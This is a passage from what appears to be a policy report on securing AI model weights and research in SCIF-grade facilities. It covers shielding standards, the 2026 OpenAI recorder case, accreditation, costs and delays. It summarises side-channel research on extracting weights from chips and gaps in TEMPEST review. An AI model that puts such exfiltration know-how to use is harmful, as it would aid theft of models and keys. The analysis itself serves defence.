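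These measures would disrupt a lab more than guarding a central store of weights would, because they restrict ordinary work. A company can choose different levels of protection for its weights and its ideas. If it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights, it might protect them against leading state agencies and protect its ideas only against professional hackers. Protecting ideas more strongly than weights does not work well, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

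### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case that began in October 2026 shows how different the two problems can be. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder around 30 September in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television about two days earlier. The recorder's contents were encrypted. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on 9 October.

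According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the complaint alleges that Alfozan had no permission to enter the room but appeared near it about six times in September. OpenAI installed a camera in the room only after finding the recorder, and the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint also describes a second recorder in a bag that Alfozan had left elsewhere in the building. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had "no indications" at that time of improper access to, or removal of, model weights, source code or customer data.

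Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Wall Street Journal. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse saying that the government did not have a "spy story." According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defense says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, while prosecutors object that this presumes their investigation is over. No court has yet decided whether Alfozan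 planted the device.

Soundproofing would have made no difference, whoever planted the device, because the microphone was inside the room. The rule on portable electronics applies most directly. An audio recorder is a high-risk device, and nobody could lawfully have brought a private one into a SCIF. But this one was about the size of a thumb, and a ban alone would not have stopped someone from carrying it in a pocket.

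Access control might have worked better. If the allegation is true, the person who planted the recorder had no right to be in the room, and the identity checks at a SCIF's entrance are meant to keep such people out. A TSCM search could have found the recorder afterward if the team looked behind the television before anyone collected the recordings. The Jerusalem Post reports an allegation that Alfozan used an AI chatbot to research both live listening and recording to a memory card. With live listening, a later search could not have protected anything already said.

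OpenAI obtained some of its most useful evidence from a camera inside the room, which the Department of Defense's SCIF rules would not allow. A camera outside the entrance could have shown who went in but not who reached behind the television. A company could compromise by installing a camera that records no sound, points at the equipment and away from screens and documents, and runs on a network that outsiders cannot reach.

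A SCIF-grade hall around OpenAI's weights would not have protected this conference room. To protect its ideas as well as its weights, a lab would have to apply the rules on entry, devices and searches to the rooms where its leaders and researchers talk, which would make their daily work somewhat harder.

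## Electromagnetic leakage and shielding

The currents inside a computer change up to billions of times a second, and each change gives off a weak electromagnetic field. The field depends partly on the data, so someone with a sensitive receiver may learn what the computer is processing without touching it or connecting to its network. The US government's code word for the study and control of such signals is TEMPEST.

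The signals can leave a room in three ways. Some spread through the air as radio waves, which pass through wallboard and glass with little loss. Others travel along the power cable, because a processor draws slightly more current for some operations than for others. Water pipes and air ducts near the equipment can also pick up the field and conduct it through the wall. Shielding the walls therefore achieves little if power lines and pipes run through them untreated.

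### The TEMPEST review

A SCIF in the United States does not automatically need shielding. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec, a government specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) reviews the construction plans and recommends measures to the accrediting official. The Department of Defense's design manual, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), tells security staff to submit the required form during planning because late changes are costly.

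For this review, the Tech Spec calls it critical to identify who else occupies the building and the buildings next door. It warns that a SCIF near the diplomatic missions of technically capable rivals may need extra measures. The CTTA can also consult a classified threat list from the National Security Agency (NSA). An AI lab's office in a city with many consulates would probably face a stricter review than a data center in farmland.

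Distance is the cheapest countermeasure. Around each SCIF is an "inspectable space," roughly the area where an eavesdropper could not practically operate or where the owner has the authority to find and remove one. The SCIF can do without radio shielding if the signals are too weak to exploit at the edge of that space. Otherwise, the CTTA directs the owner to install shielding, and doors and windows may also need treatment.

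Pipes and wires need their own measures. Builders can ground a metal pipe or interrupt it with a dielectric break, a short section that does not conduct electricity. Electricity should enter the SCIF at a single point, which makes it simpler to install filters that let the supply current through and block the higher frequencies that carry information. To avoid cutting into the shield, electricians must run cables along the surface of a shielded wall or build a second wall in front of it.

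Owners also separate "red" equipment and wiring, which carry sensitive information in readable form, from "black" equipment and wiring, which carry only encrypted or non-sensitive information. When a red cable runs beside a black one, its signal can leak into the black cable and leave the building on it. Separation takes up floor space, and *UFC 4-010-05* warns that a standard telecommunications room may be too small for several networks. Optical fiber avoids much of the problem because glass does not conduct electricity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) applies the same colors to whole areas. Red Zones may hold or process protected information, while Black Zones have no network path to it.

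A private company would struggle to copy this process. The government classifies TEMPEST weaknesses and recommended measures as at least Confidential once they are tied to a physical location, so a builder cannot look up what a similar site needed. Phil Chance, the president of Adamo Security, writes that there are too few CTTAs and that their advice varies from one project to the next. He has consulted on hundreds of SCIF projects but has communicated directly with only one CTTA. A lab without a government sponsor would have no CTTA. Thiergart and colleagues assign the accrediting official's role to the company's chief security officer or site security manager, but their list of substitutions has no replacement for the CTTA.

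### Foil and full enclosures

Engineers measure shielding in decibels. A 40-decibel shield cuts a signal's power 10,000-fold. In open air, power also falls with the square of the distance once the receiver is well away from the source, so engineers can compare a shield to extra distance from the eavesdropper.

| Reduction | Share of the power that remains | Equivalent increase in distance |
|---|---|---|
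| 20 dB | 1 in 100 | 10 times |
| 40 dB | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 100 dB | 1 in 10 billion | 100,000 times |

The radio signal from a server is about 46 decibels weaker at a fence 200 meters away than at 1 meter. A large, well-guarded site can therefore protect against radio leakage as well as a fairly good foil wall. Distance gives less protection against signals on power lines and pipes, which do not spread out as they travel, and none against a receiver that an insider has hidden next to the server.

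Contractors often give 40 decibels as the shielding target for SCIFs. Davis Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* describes it as a new minimum for frequencies between 10 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. The Tech Spec's section on radio protection for walls sets no such number and leaves the decision to the CTTA. Davis Construction seems to describe the same unconfirmed overhaul of ICD 705 as the law-firm alert for landlords. A company can reasonably use 40 decibels as a design goal for foil, but should not present it as a federal requirement.

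The government seems to be moving toward more shielding. According to Chance, the Defense Intelligence Agency announced in a November 2022 memo that every existing and future SCIF must have shielding on all surfaces. It withdrew the memo four days later but advised planners to allow for shielding in future projects. Chance adds that in July 2023 the Navy ordered shielding in its SCIFs for new construction and renovations. Slides from NAVFAC Far East (2024), a Navy construction command, list a guide specification for radio shielding as still under development.

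The stricter standard is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106. It covers complete enclosures, with no opening that weakens the shield. Every line that enters needs an isolating device, and the power filters must attenuate signals by at least 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. The attenuation required of the enclosure itself varies with frequency. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, published in In Compliance Magazine, gives it as 100 decibels at 10 gigahertz. An enclosure that meets this requirement lets through a millionth of the power that a 40-decibel wall does.

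NSA lets the contractor choose the material and accepts bolted panels as well as welded enclosures, which the military's Unified Facilities Guide Specifications cover in *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011). The contractor must guarantee the attenuation for five years. Testers measure it at 13 combinations of field type and frequency, on every 180 square feet of surface and around all doors, ducts and filters. The worst result determines the whole enclosure's rating, so an otherwise excellent room can fail because of one badly fitted door.

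Foil in the walls alone falls far short of NSA 94-106. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) notes that the ICD 705 approach often relies on distance and does not by itself secure a building against radio leakage. A CTTA can ask for shielded floors and ceilings, special doors and filters, but even with these additions, a typical SCIF design would need substantial changes to meet the NSA standard.

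Air vents in a SCIF need separate protection against burglary and radio leakage. The steel bars across the larger ducts are six inches apart. A graphics processor running at about 2.5 gigahertz gives off waves less than five inches long, which pass easily between the bars. To block them, builders have to fill the opening with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes that still lets air through. A server hall needs a lot of air or water for cooling, and therefore many protected openings.

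### The documents behind the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues want every Red Zone to have radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and only wired equipment, in line with a 1992 memorandum called NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92. Within the Weight Enclave, where computers have direct access to the protected weights, the racks would also have to meet NSA 94-106.

The 1992 memorandum is an odd choice for a building standard because it concerns laboratory tests of equipment, and an architect cannot use it to determine how much attenuation a wall needs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center instead refers SCIF owners to TEMPEST guidance from ODNI and the Committee on National Security Systems, the successor to the committee that issued the 1992 memorandum. That committee's guidance on installing red and black equipment, CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, dates from 2014. Chance overlooks this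 document in complaining that all the government's TEMPEST references are more than 25 years old, but both documents that the SL5 Standard relies on are that old. Processors have become much faster and receivers much better since the 1990s, so a company should ask a current TEMPEST specialist before it orders hundreds of racks to a 1994 specification.

### How long a leak would take

The same leak can be disastrous for an encryption key but almost harmless for a model, because a strong key is 256 bits and a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. The table assumes that an eavesdropper receives every bit correctly and without interruption.

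| Leak rate | Time for one terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 254,000 years | About 4 minutes |
| 1,000 bits per second | About 254 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Capturing a two-terabyte model would take twice as long as the middle column shows. Even at a million bits per second, the eavesdropper would have to stay in place for about six months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The eavesdropper could capture an encryption key almost at once. Leakage therefore threatens keys far more than whole weight files, although a stolen key is useful only to someone who also obtains the encrypted file.

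Equipment does not normally leak its keys in a steady stream like the one in the table, but malicious software could produce something close to it by varying the processor's workload to send a signal. An attacker might try this against a computer with no network connection, where limits on network bandwidth do not apply.

Shielding slows such a leak. When a signal is already much weaker than the background noise, its maximum data rate falls roughly in proportion to its power. Suppose a leak of 1,000 bits per second meets this condition. A 40-decibel shield reduces it to one bit every ten seconds, but the whole key still leaks in 43 minutes. A 100-decibel shield extends that time to about 81 years.

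If the leak is faster, at a million bits per second before shielding, 40 decibels of shielding lengthen the theft of a terabyte from 93 days to about 2,500 years, but the key still takes less than three seconds. Foil that is more than enough for the weights can therefore be almost useless for the keys. If the company keeps its keys in separate hardware, it can put that hardware in a small NSA-grade enclosure with far less effort than shielding the hall would take. Replacing keys regularly also helps, though it cannot protect an encrypted copy that a thief has already taken.

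### What researchers have recovered from neural networks

An eavesdropper might also try to infer the weights from the physical effects of the calculation. The attacker records the chip's power use or electromagnetic field many times and looks for statistical evidence of the weights in these recordings, which are called traces. The published attacks on weights assume that the attacker knows the inputs, and often that the attacker can choose them.

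The newest results are discouraging for the attacker. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an eavesdropper who receives a noise-free signal. The eavesdropper could build a working copy of a simple eight-layer image network from 5,000 traces and of an 11-layer one from 20,000, but 200,000 traces were not enough for a 21-layer network. Breaking AES, a standard encryption method, took fewer than ten traces under the same conditions. The number of traces required grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights made little difference.

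Two features of neural networks explain the gap. The data vary less and less as they pass through the layers, which leaves the attacker with less to compare. Computers also round the results of long sums, so different weights can produce the same number. A thief does not need every weight to be exact, and Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy took far fewer traces than an exact one. But a small amount of noise raised the number of traces required up to 100-fold, and with realistic noise the first layer alone took more than ten million. The researchers know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model, even from small devices in the attacker's hands.

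Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, detected leakage related to a model's weights from farther away than earlier work had. They ran a language model with about a billion weights on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and detected the leakage with an antenna 25 centimeters away, then 100 centimeters away behind glass. At 100 centimeters, they used two million traces to look for a single weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. The correct value ranked near the top of 5,106 candidates. At 25 centimeters, one million traces gave a better result.

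That is still far from stealing a model. The same researchers estimate that an attacker who lacked the neighboring weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, a computer testing a thousand trillion combinations a second would need up to 560 years. The attacker would have fewer weights to recover if a company had adapted a public model by changing only a few of them, because the rest could be downloaded. Horvath and colleagues describe the long-distance attack as not yet practical and expect metal shielding to stop it. In their close-range experiments, they held a probe almost touching the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and needed only about 10,000 traces to identify a weight in a two-layer network.

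Only one of these experiments involved a chip made for data centers. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power use of an NVIDIA A40 while it ran several language models. The recordings varied with each model's number of layers and other design features, which could help someone identify the model, but they did not reveal the weights.

An attack called BarraCUDA recovered weights, but from a much smaller machine. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the researchers held a probe close to the processor of a Jetson Nano, recorded about 15 million traces over ten days, and extracted weights and other parameters from the layers of an image network. Earlier, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a graphics processor's magnetic signal to reconstruct the arrangement of a network's layers, but not its weights.

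None of these studies measured a data hall with thousands of accelerators running at once. The signal from any one chip should be harder to isolate when many run together, though an attacker can offset some of the noise by taking more recordings. A proprietary frontier model is also larger than any model in these experiments, and the attacker could not download most of it.

### Shielding the hall or only the racks

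Few commercial data centers have any protection of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes leaked emissions among the ways to attack an AI lab. Both give good reason to take the risk seriously, but neither shows that a company should enclose an entire hall in metal shielding.

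The best argument for shielding the hall is that public research may be a poor guide to what a state can do. Thiergart and colleagues want protection from operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of the published state of the art. Chance recalls an accrediting official who praised a SCIF's TEMPEST measures and then remarked that all of them were already known to be compromised. The official gave no details, so this is weak evidence, but anyone with better evidence probably couldn't publish it. A hall-wide shield also covers the cables between racks and equipment nobody thought to protect. Adding one to a working data center would be very disruptive, so a company has to decide early.

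However, an attacker outside the fence has to pick out one weak signal at a great distance, and even researchers a meter from a single card recovered very little. The owner can make the attack harder by letting only cleared staff send inputs to the model, so that an outsider does not know what the chips are processing. A public service cannot do this, because anyone with an account can send inputs. A shielded hall is also expensive and harder to cool. A state with a billion dollars might get more from recruiting an employee or breaking into the network.

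Shielded racks look like a sensible compromise, because the company shields only the machines that hold the weights. They also help in a shared building, where another customer's equipment may be a few meters away, too close for distance to offer protection. The savings depend on the number of racks. A hall 100 meters long, 50 meters wide and 6 meters high has 11,800 square meters of floor, walls and ceiling to shield. A rack 0.6 meters wide, 1.2 meters deep and 2.2 meters high has a surface of about 9.4 square meters. Shielding 100 such racks therefore takes about 940 square meters of metal, about a twelfth of what the hall needs. Shielding 1,000 racks takes about 9,400 square meters, or 80 percent of what the hall needs, and every rack needs its own door, filters and cooling openings.

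Both options require a lot of testing. Under NSA 94-106, the hall would need measurements at about 700 places, with 13 readings at each, plus tests around every door and duct. An enclosure of any size needs tests at four or more places, so a thousand racks would need tests at 4,000 places at least. However, NSA lets a contractor test a similar sample at its factory if it does not assemble the enclosures on site. This would make racks much cheaper to approve, but the company would have to trust that the untested racks are as good as the sample and that technicians close each door properly after repairs. A rack's shield also stops working whenever a technician opens the rack while it is running. A shielded hall with two sets of doors at the entrance avoids that problem.

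Shielded racks are therefore the better choice for key-storage hardware, backup copies and a modest group of inference servers. They make less sense for a large training run, which spreads the weights over most of the hall. For such a run, a company could start with distance, power filters and treated pipes, then have specialists measure the emissions that reach the fence before it pays for more protection. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a Weight Enclave needs isolation at the level of the rack, the room or the building, and whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced version.

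The rule that every Red Zone needs radio shielding is easier to defend for offices than for data halls. The SL5 network may extend to offices in places such as San Francisco, where a stranger can rent the room next door. Researchers have long been able to read screens from their emissions, and an office screen may show a research idea or a password in plain text. An eavesdropper would need only a few readable lines, not a terabyte of data. Putting foil in the walls of a few offices also costs much less than shielding a data hall.

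## Accreditation, its price and its duration

A finished room becomes a SCIF only when a government official signs a letter of accreditation. An AI company could use the same builders, locks and record-keeping as a defense contractor and still have no official to sign that letter.

### From sponsor to letter

An agency that needs SCI work done must first have an accrediting official sponsor the project. A site security manager then handles security at the site and is the official's single point of contact. On a small job, someone already working there can take on the role, while a large job may need a full-time manager.

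Before construction, the two write a construction security plan, which covers who may enter the site and how the builders protect the drawings. ODNI forbids anyone to put plans that identify a SCIF on the internet or an unprotected computer system without encryption. The designers and builders must be American companies that use US persons, who include permanent residents as well as citizens. Cleared staff must escort any builders without clearances who have to enter a working SCIF during a renovation.

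The accrediting official must approve the design concept, the security plan and the final design before construction starts. Late changes are expensive, and some faults are hard to find afterward because wallboard hides the mesh and studs. During construction, the site security manager regularly inspects the work and reports any breach of the security plan to the official within three business days.

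The official or a designee then inspects the finished room and reviews its file, which includes a detailed description of the room (the Fixed Facility Checklist), operating procedures, emergency plans, the construction security plan and any waiver requests. A Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA) must verify the countermeasures against electromagnetic leakage. The official can also order a search for hidden devices.

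Under ODNI's ICS 705-2 standard, the accreditation letter identifies the SCIF and gives its storage category, acoustic requirements, start date and any waivers, so it covers a particular use. A lab with a room accredited for closed storage and ordinary conversation could not leave servers holding SCI running there overnight without a new approval.

### How long accreditation lasts

Adamo Security reports that, since the March 2022 revision of this standard, accreditation letters must include an expiration date where one applies. The date is based on the estimated end of the contract that the SCIF supports. An owner who needs more time must apply at least 30 days before the expiration date. Adamo Security suspects that the government wants to reduce the number of SCIFs it no longer needs.

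The sponsoring agency must also re-evaluate each SCIF at least every five years. It must reaccredit the SCIF under current standards after a major modification or a change in the threat or the sensitivity of the work. An office may go many years without a major modification, but the owner of a server hall may rebuild its power and cooling for each new generation of chips.

When a SCIF loses its accreditation, the agency reports this to a central register, and staff remove all SCI and anything that would reveal what the room was for. If the owner keeps the room controlled at the lower Secret level, the accrediting official can re-accredit it once within a year under the old standards. Since 2022, officials have also been able to consider re-accrediting rooms that have been out of use for longer.

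These rules suit intelligence work, which ends when a contract does, but they suit model weights less well because a lab still has to protect them after the contract expires.

### Mitigations, waivers and other agencies

A SCIF does not have to match the standard drawings exactly. If an old building makes the usual design impractical, the accrediting official can accept a mitigation, another measure that addresses the same risk. A waiver is for exceptional cases in which no mitigation is good enough, and the head of the intelligence agency or a designee must approve it. The request must include which mitigations the official considered, what risk remains and when the SCIF will meet the standard.

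To get a waiver to exceed the standard, an agency must document a risk that justifies the extra protection. Otherwise, an agency could demand thicker walls at will and refuse rooms that other agencies had approved.

Every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that has no waivers, provided it uses the room as the accreditation letter allows. An agency that moves in as a tenant signs a co-use agreement and normally pays for any changes it needs, while the original accrediting official keeps control. Minor uses, such as storing another organization's SCI for up to seven days or occasionally lending out a conference room, need no agreement.

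Contractors find that agencies apply the rule less uniformly than it is written. In the *Transcript of the 74th Meeting* (2025) of NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, Kathy Andrews of the defense company Northrop Grumman asked for a way to settle disputes between agencies over shared facilities. Tessa Dutko, a policy officer at the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, gave the example of a SCIF owner that counts two outer layers of protection as security in depth when another agency may not accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides such questions case by case for contractors, according to NISPPAC (2024).

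An AI lab gains little from acceptance by other agencies unless several of them want to use its building. But the disputes are a warning for any company that plans to judge its own compliance, because even officials who assess compliance professionally interpret the same text differently.

### Three ways around the legal obstacle

An AI company cannot accredit its own facility, and a model it trains with its own money on public and licensed data normally contains no SCI. The SCIF rules therefore give intelligence agencies no reason to sponsor a building just because it holds valuable weights.

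A lab that does classified work for an intelligence agency under a government contract can obtain a sponsor. It also needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may handle classified information. In May 2025, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency put the average wait at 43 days for simple cases and 284 days for complex ones involving foreign ownership or influence, according to NISPPAC records. A lab with large foreign investors could face the longer wait.

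The accreditation would cover the agency's work and last about as long as the contract. The agency might let the lab keep a copy of a model in the SCIF to analyze intelligence, but the copies that serve paying customers would remain elsewhere, and a thief could get the weights by stealing any one of them. The lab would also give up some control over the machines it runs for the government. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-12 lets the National Security Agency issue emergency directives that apply, even without the contractors' consent, to contractors who operate national security systems.

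The government cannot classify a private company's model as Top Secret just by deciding to. The president's main order on classification, Executive Order 13526, applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. For nuclear weapons, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain design information no matter who creates it. A comparable rule for AI would probably need a new law.

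Even then, Top Secret weights would not automatically be SCI. They would need the ordinary protection for Top Secret information unless they also revealed something about intelligence work. Classification would be a heavy burden on a commercial lab, because everyone with access to the weights would need a clearance and the government would have to approve every data center that held a copy. Classification makes more sense for a model that the government commissions for its own use.

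Under private certification, a company can build to the SCIF rules and have its own staff confirm compliance, as the draft SL5 Standard proposes. The company needs no sponsor, contract or new law and can certify any building it chooses, but no agency has to accept the certification.

A lab could combine these routes by using an accredited room for its government work and certifying the rest itself. Private certification is the only route currently available for the commercial copies of its weights.

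### Is private certification worth anything?

*Open Questions*, a list that accompanies the draft SL5 Standard, asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

One argument for building to the standard without accreditation is that a burglar faces the same obstacles either way, provided the company builds Wall B correctly and its guards arrive within five minutes. The company also avoids waiting for an official. It can exceed the standard without a waiver and drop rules that make no sense for servers, such as the ban on cameras inside.

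The government also lets contractors approve some of their own facilities, such as open storage areas for ordinary classified material. An industry representative told NISPPAC (2026) that the government had allowed this years ago and then stopped, and that early reports on its return were very positive. Contractors benefit from the change, so their praise is weak evidence that the rooms are secure.

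The Department of Defense does something similar for sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers. It had planned to start the next phase of its certification program in November 2026 but suspended that plan. For now it relies on self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, according to its chief information officer.

However, these contractors need government permission to approve their own rooms, and an agency can inspect them and put their contracts at risk. An AI lab that certifies its own building answers to no outside body. Its chief security officer works for the executives who pay for the building and want researchers to move in quickly. If an inspection finds that a wall lacks its steel mesh, the officer has to tell those executives to tear the wall open and delay the move.

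The draft SL5 Standard makes this conflict worse by letting the site security manager certify the building. In a government project, the manager oversees construction and an outside official judges the result, but under the draft the same person could do both. A private certifier also lacks the classified threat information that helps an accrediting official decide whether the basic requirements are enough.

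A lab could fix much of this without the government. It could hire an outside firm with former accrediting officials and CTTAs, have it inspect the walls before they are closed, and have it report to the board rather than the project's managers. The lab could also share some of the findings with customers or a regulator. Private certification with such a check is a reasonable substitute for accreditation of the physical building, but without one it shows little more than that the company believes it followed the rules. The lab should also keep the full construction file from the first day, in case it later seeks accreditation.

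### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Commercial accounts disagree about the recent changes to ICD 705. Stolley and colleagues treat the overhaul as complete. *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a property-press article from Bisnow, dates it to March 2025 and cites the same law firm on its scale. A software vendor's article in Intelligence Community News (2026) also cites the firm but calls the directive "reportedly mid-overhaul." The Security Industry Association describes only the January 2025 memorandum on older SCIFs.

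The official record supports the Security Industry Association on the main point. ODNI does not appear to have published the memorandum, but Dutko explained it to NISPPAC on 28 May 2025. Dutko said that the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center had issued it in January because older SCIFs no longer gave enough protection against current threats. The older SCIFs made up half or more of all SCIFs. Agencies had 120 days to report which of their SCIFs fell short. Upgrade plans were due by the end of 2025, and the upgrades by the end of 2028.

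The memorandum therefore enforced the existing standard. The burden varied between agencies. According to NISPPAC, the Department of Homeland Security had already reported that all 204 of its SCIFs complied.

Dutko described most of the new rules as drafts:

| Document | Proposed change | Status in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICS 705-1 | A standard form for assessing risk and clearer criteria for security in depth | Draft, due by the end of 2025 |
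| ICS 705-3 | Compulsory instruments for acoustic tests | Draft, due around spring 2026 |
| ICS 705-4 | Measures for bringing foreign partners into SCIFs | Issued about six months earlier |
| ICS 705-5 | Rules for data centers that handle SCI | Draft, under discussion with cloud companies |
| Tech Spec | Revisions to all 14 chapters | Draft |

NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025), the official minutes, likewise records only that ODNI planned to revise the Tech Spec. The revisions ran late, and in March 2026 contractors were still waiting for the new ICS 705-1. An industry representative told NISPPAC that departures from government had made it harder to set timelines and priorities. Stolley and colleagues seem to have treated the January memorandum and the drafts as one finished reform. Their practical advice may still be useful, because some agencies already ask for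 shielding and the next rules may require more.

The evidence that a second memorandum withdrew the compliance plans in May 2026 is weaker. It comes from Cushman & Wakefield, and the memorandum's text does not appear to be public either. Individual agencies can still set their own dates. Cushman & Wakefield advises contractors to keep building, but it earns money from such projects.

Neither memorandum binds an AI company that holds no SCI. A company designing a SCIF-grade building now should follow version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec and leave room for radio shielding. It should also test its soundproofing with instruments, which costs little and would meet the proposed rule. The data center draft could matter most for model weights because it concerns the kind of building where they are kept. Cloud companies told ODNI that parts of the draft would be a major challenge and asked for more freedom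 to agree on alternatives with their accrediting officials.

### What a research suite would cost

Plante Moran, an accounting firm, estimates that a large SCIF costs around $500 per square foot to build and that small or complex ones often cost more than $1,000. Bisnow reports that construction frequently exceeds $500 per square foot. Isaac Fisher writes in a Security Industry Association article that a SCIF costs several times as much as ordinary office space.

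None of these is a neutral survey of completed projects. Plante Moran helps clients build, rent or buy SCIFs, and Bisnow's readers and sources include landlords, brokers and architects. Plante Moran also attributes part of the cost to a requirement that everyone who works on the construction be a US citizen, which is stricter than ODNI's rule. Dutko said in 2025 that ODNI was considering adopting that requirement, but in March 2026 ODNI's representative could not tell the committee whether it still was. The government may not know its own costs much better. In late 2024 the Department of Defense was trying again to add up what it and its contractors spend on securing classified information, according to NISPPAC.

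Suppose an AI lab rents a 10,000-square-foot suite for 50 researchers, or 200 square feet each including meeting rooms and corridors. The rent is $60 per square foot per year, and the suite is empty for 18 months while the lab waits for accreditation.

| | At $500 per square foot | At $1,000 per square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $5 million | $10 million |
| Rent during the wait | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
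| Total before opening | $5.9 million | $10.9 million |
| Total per researcher | $118,000 | $218,000 |

If the lab would otherwise have built an ordinary office at $200 per square foot, it would have spent $2 million of the construction cost anyway. Security then adds $3 million to $8 million, plus the rent.

Running costs can be as important as construction costs. Someone has to respond to an alarm within five minutes at any time of day, and if the building has no guards of its own, the lab must pay for them. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. At $50 an hour, that costs $438,000 a year, or nearly $4.4 million over ten years, which is not far below the lower construction estimate. The lab may need two guards on duty, so that one can respond while the other stays at the entrance.

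These sums are modest for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars or more to train a single model, so construction cost is a poor reason for a frontier lab to reject a SCIF-grade research suite, although it could be prohibitive for a small company. Prices per square foot of office space are of little use for estimating the cost of a data center, where most of the money goes to power, cooling and chips.

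Established contractors object more to rebuilding old rooms than to building new ones. Their representative told NISPPAC that many companies have no spare space to use during reconstruction. The representative also argued that senior security managers with an extra million dollars would spend it on insider threats, cyberattacks and suppliers before electromagnetic leakage. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, has published a similar complaint that the application of ICD 705 has shifted from managing risk to checking compliance, which raises costs. Contractors have an interest in cheaper rules, but their priorities are plausible for an AI lab too, because its weights are on computers that attackers may be able to reach through a network.

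### How long it takes

The usual estimate for accreditation is 12 to 18 months, but people who quote it do not all measure the same thing.

| Who gives the estimate | Duration | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plante Moran | 6 to 18 months | Accreditation, without planning and construction |
| Stolley and colleagues | 12 to 18 months, possibly longer | Accreditation itself |
| Contractors' representative, in the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes | 12 to 18 months | Accreditation of a facility |
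| Cushman & Wakefield | 12 to 24 months or longer | Planning, construction and accreditation together |

The figures are hard to reconcile if accreditation starts only after construction ends. Stolley and colleagues give 12 months as the lower end for accreditation alone, so a total of 12 months would leave no time for planning or construction. Accreditation probably overlaps with those stages, because the official reviews the design before building begins. Some people may count accreditation from that review and others from the final inspection.

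Suppose design takes 6 months, construction takes 12, and accreditation takes 18. The lab waits three years if accreditation begins only after construction is finished, and two years if both begin at the same time. In either case, the lab has to design the suite for models it has not yet trained.

Everyone cited in the table has some reason to stress delay. Lawyers and advisers want clients to seek help early, and contractors are asking the government to relax its rules. But the contractors also experience the delays themselves, and their figure agrees with Stolley and colleagues' figure. A lab seeking accreditation should therefore plan for at least a year and a half of official review, and try to schedule as much of it as possible during construction.

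The classified computers inside the facility need their own approval, which is faster. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency took an average of 64 days for these approvals in early 2026, against a limit of 90 days.

A company that certifies its own building avoids the government's queue but still has to design, build and inspect it. Skipping the inspections would save time but remove most of the certificate's value.

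### Too few reviewers

Part of the delay comes from the shortage of CTTAs, which Andrews raised with the committee in 2024. In May 2025 contractors proposed to NISPPAC that companies hire qualified CTTAs to test their SCIFs and that the government accept the results in place of its own tests.

The Central Intelligence Agency's representative replied that the agency doesn't carry out such tests because it lacks the resources. It accredits a SCIF without them if the owner builds to its specifications, and it prefers that companies not pay for their own tests. This saves time, but a review of the drawings would not reveal a leak around a badly fitted door, so even an official accreditation may rest partly on trust in the builder.

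The government is also developing a tool that rates the risk of electromagnetic leakage at each site. It could let the few available specialists focus on the most exposed SCIFs, but contractors complain that early versions rate almost every site as high risk.

If several AI labs sought accreditation at once, they would join the same queue as defense contractors. Labs that certify their own buildings would put less pressure on government staff, but they would compete to hire the same people as consultants. A lab that wants a credible outside inspection should hire its TEMPEST specialist before it chooses a site, when distance from the neighbors can still replace some of the shielding.

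### Renting a SCIF

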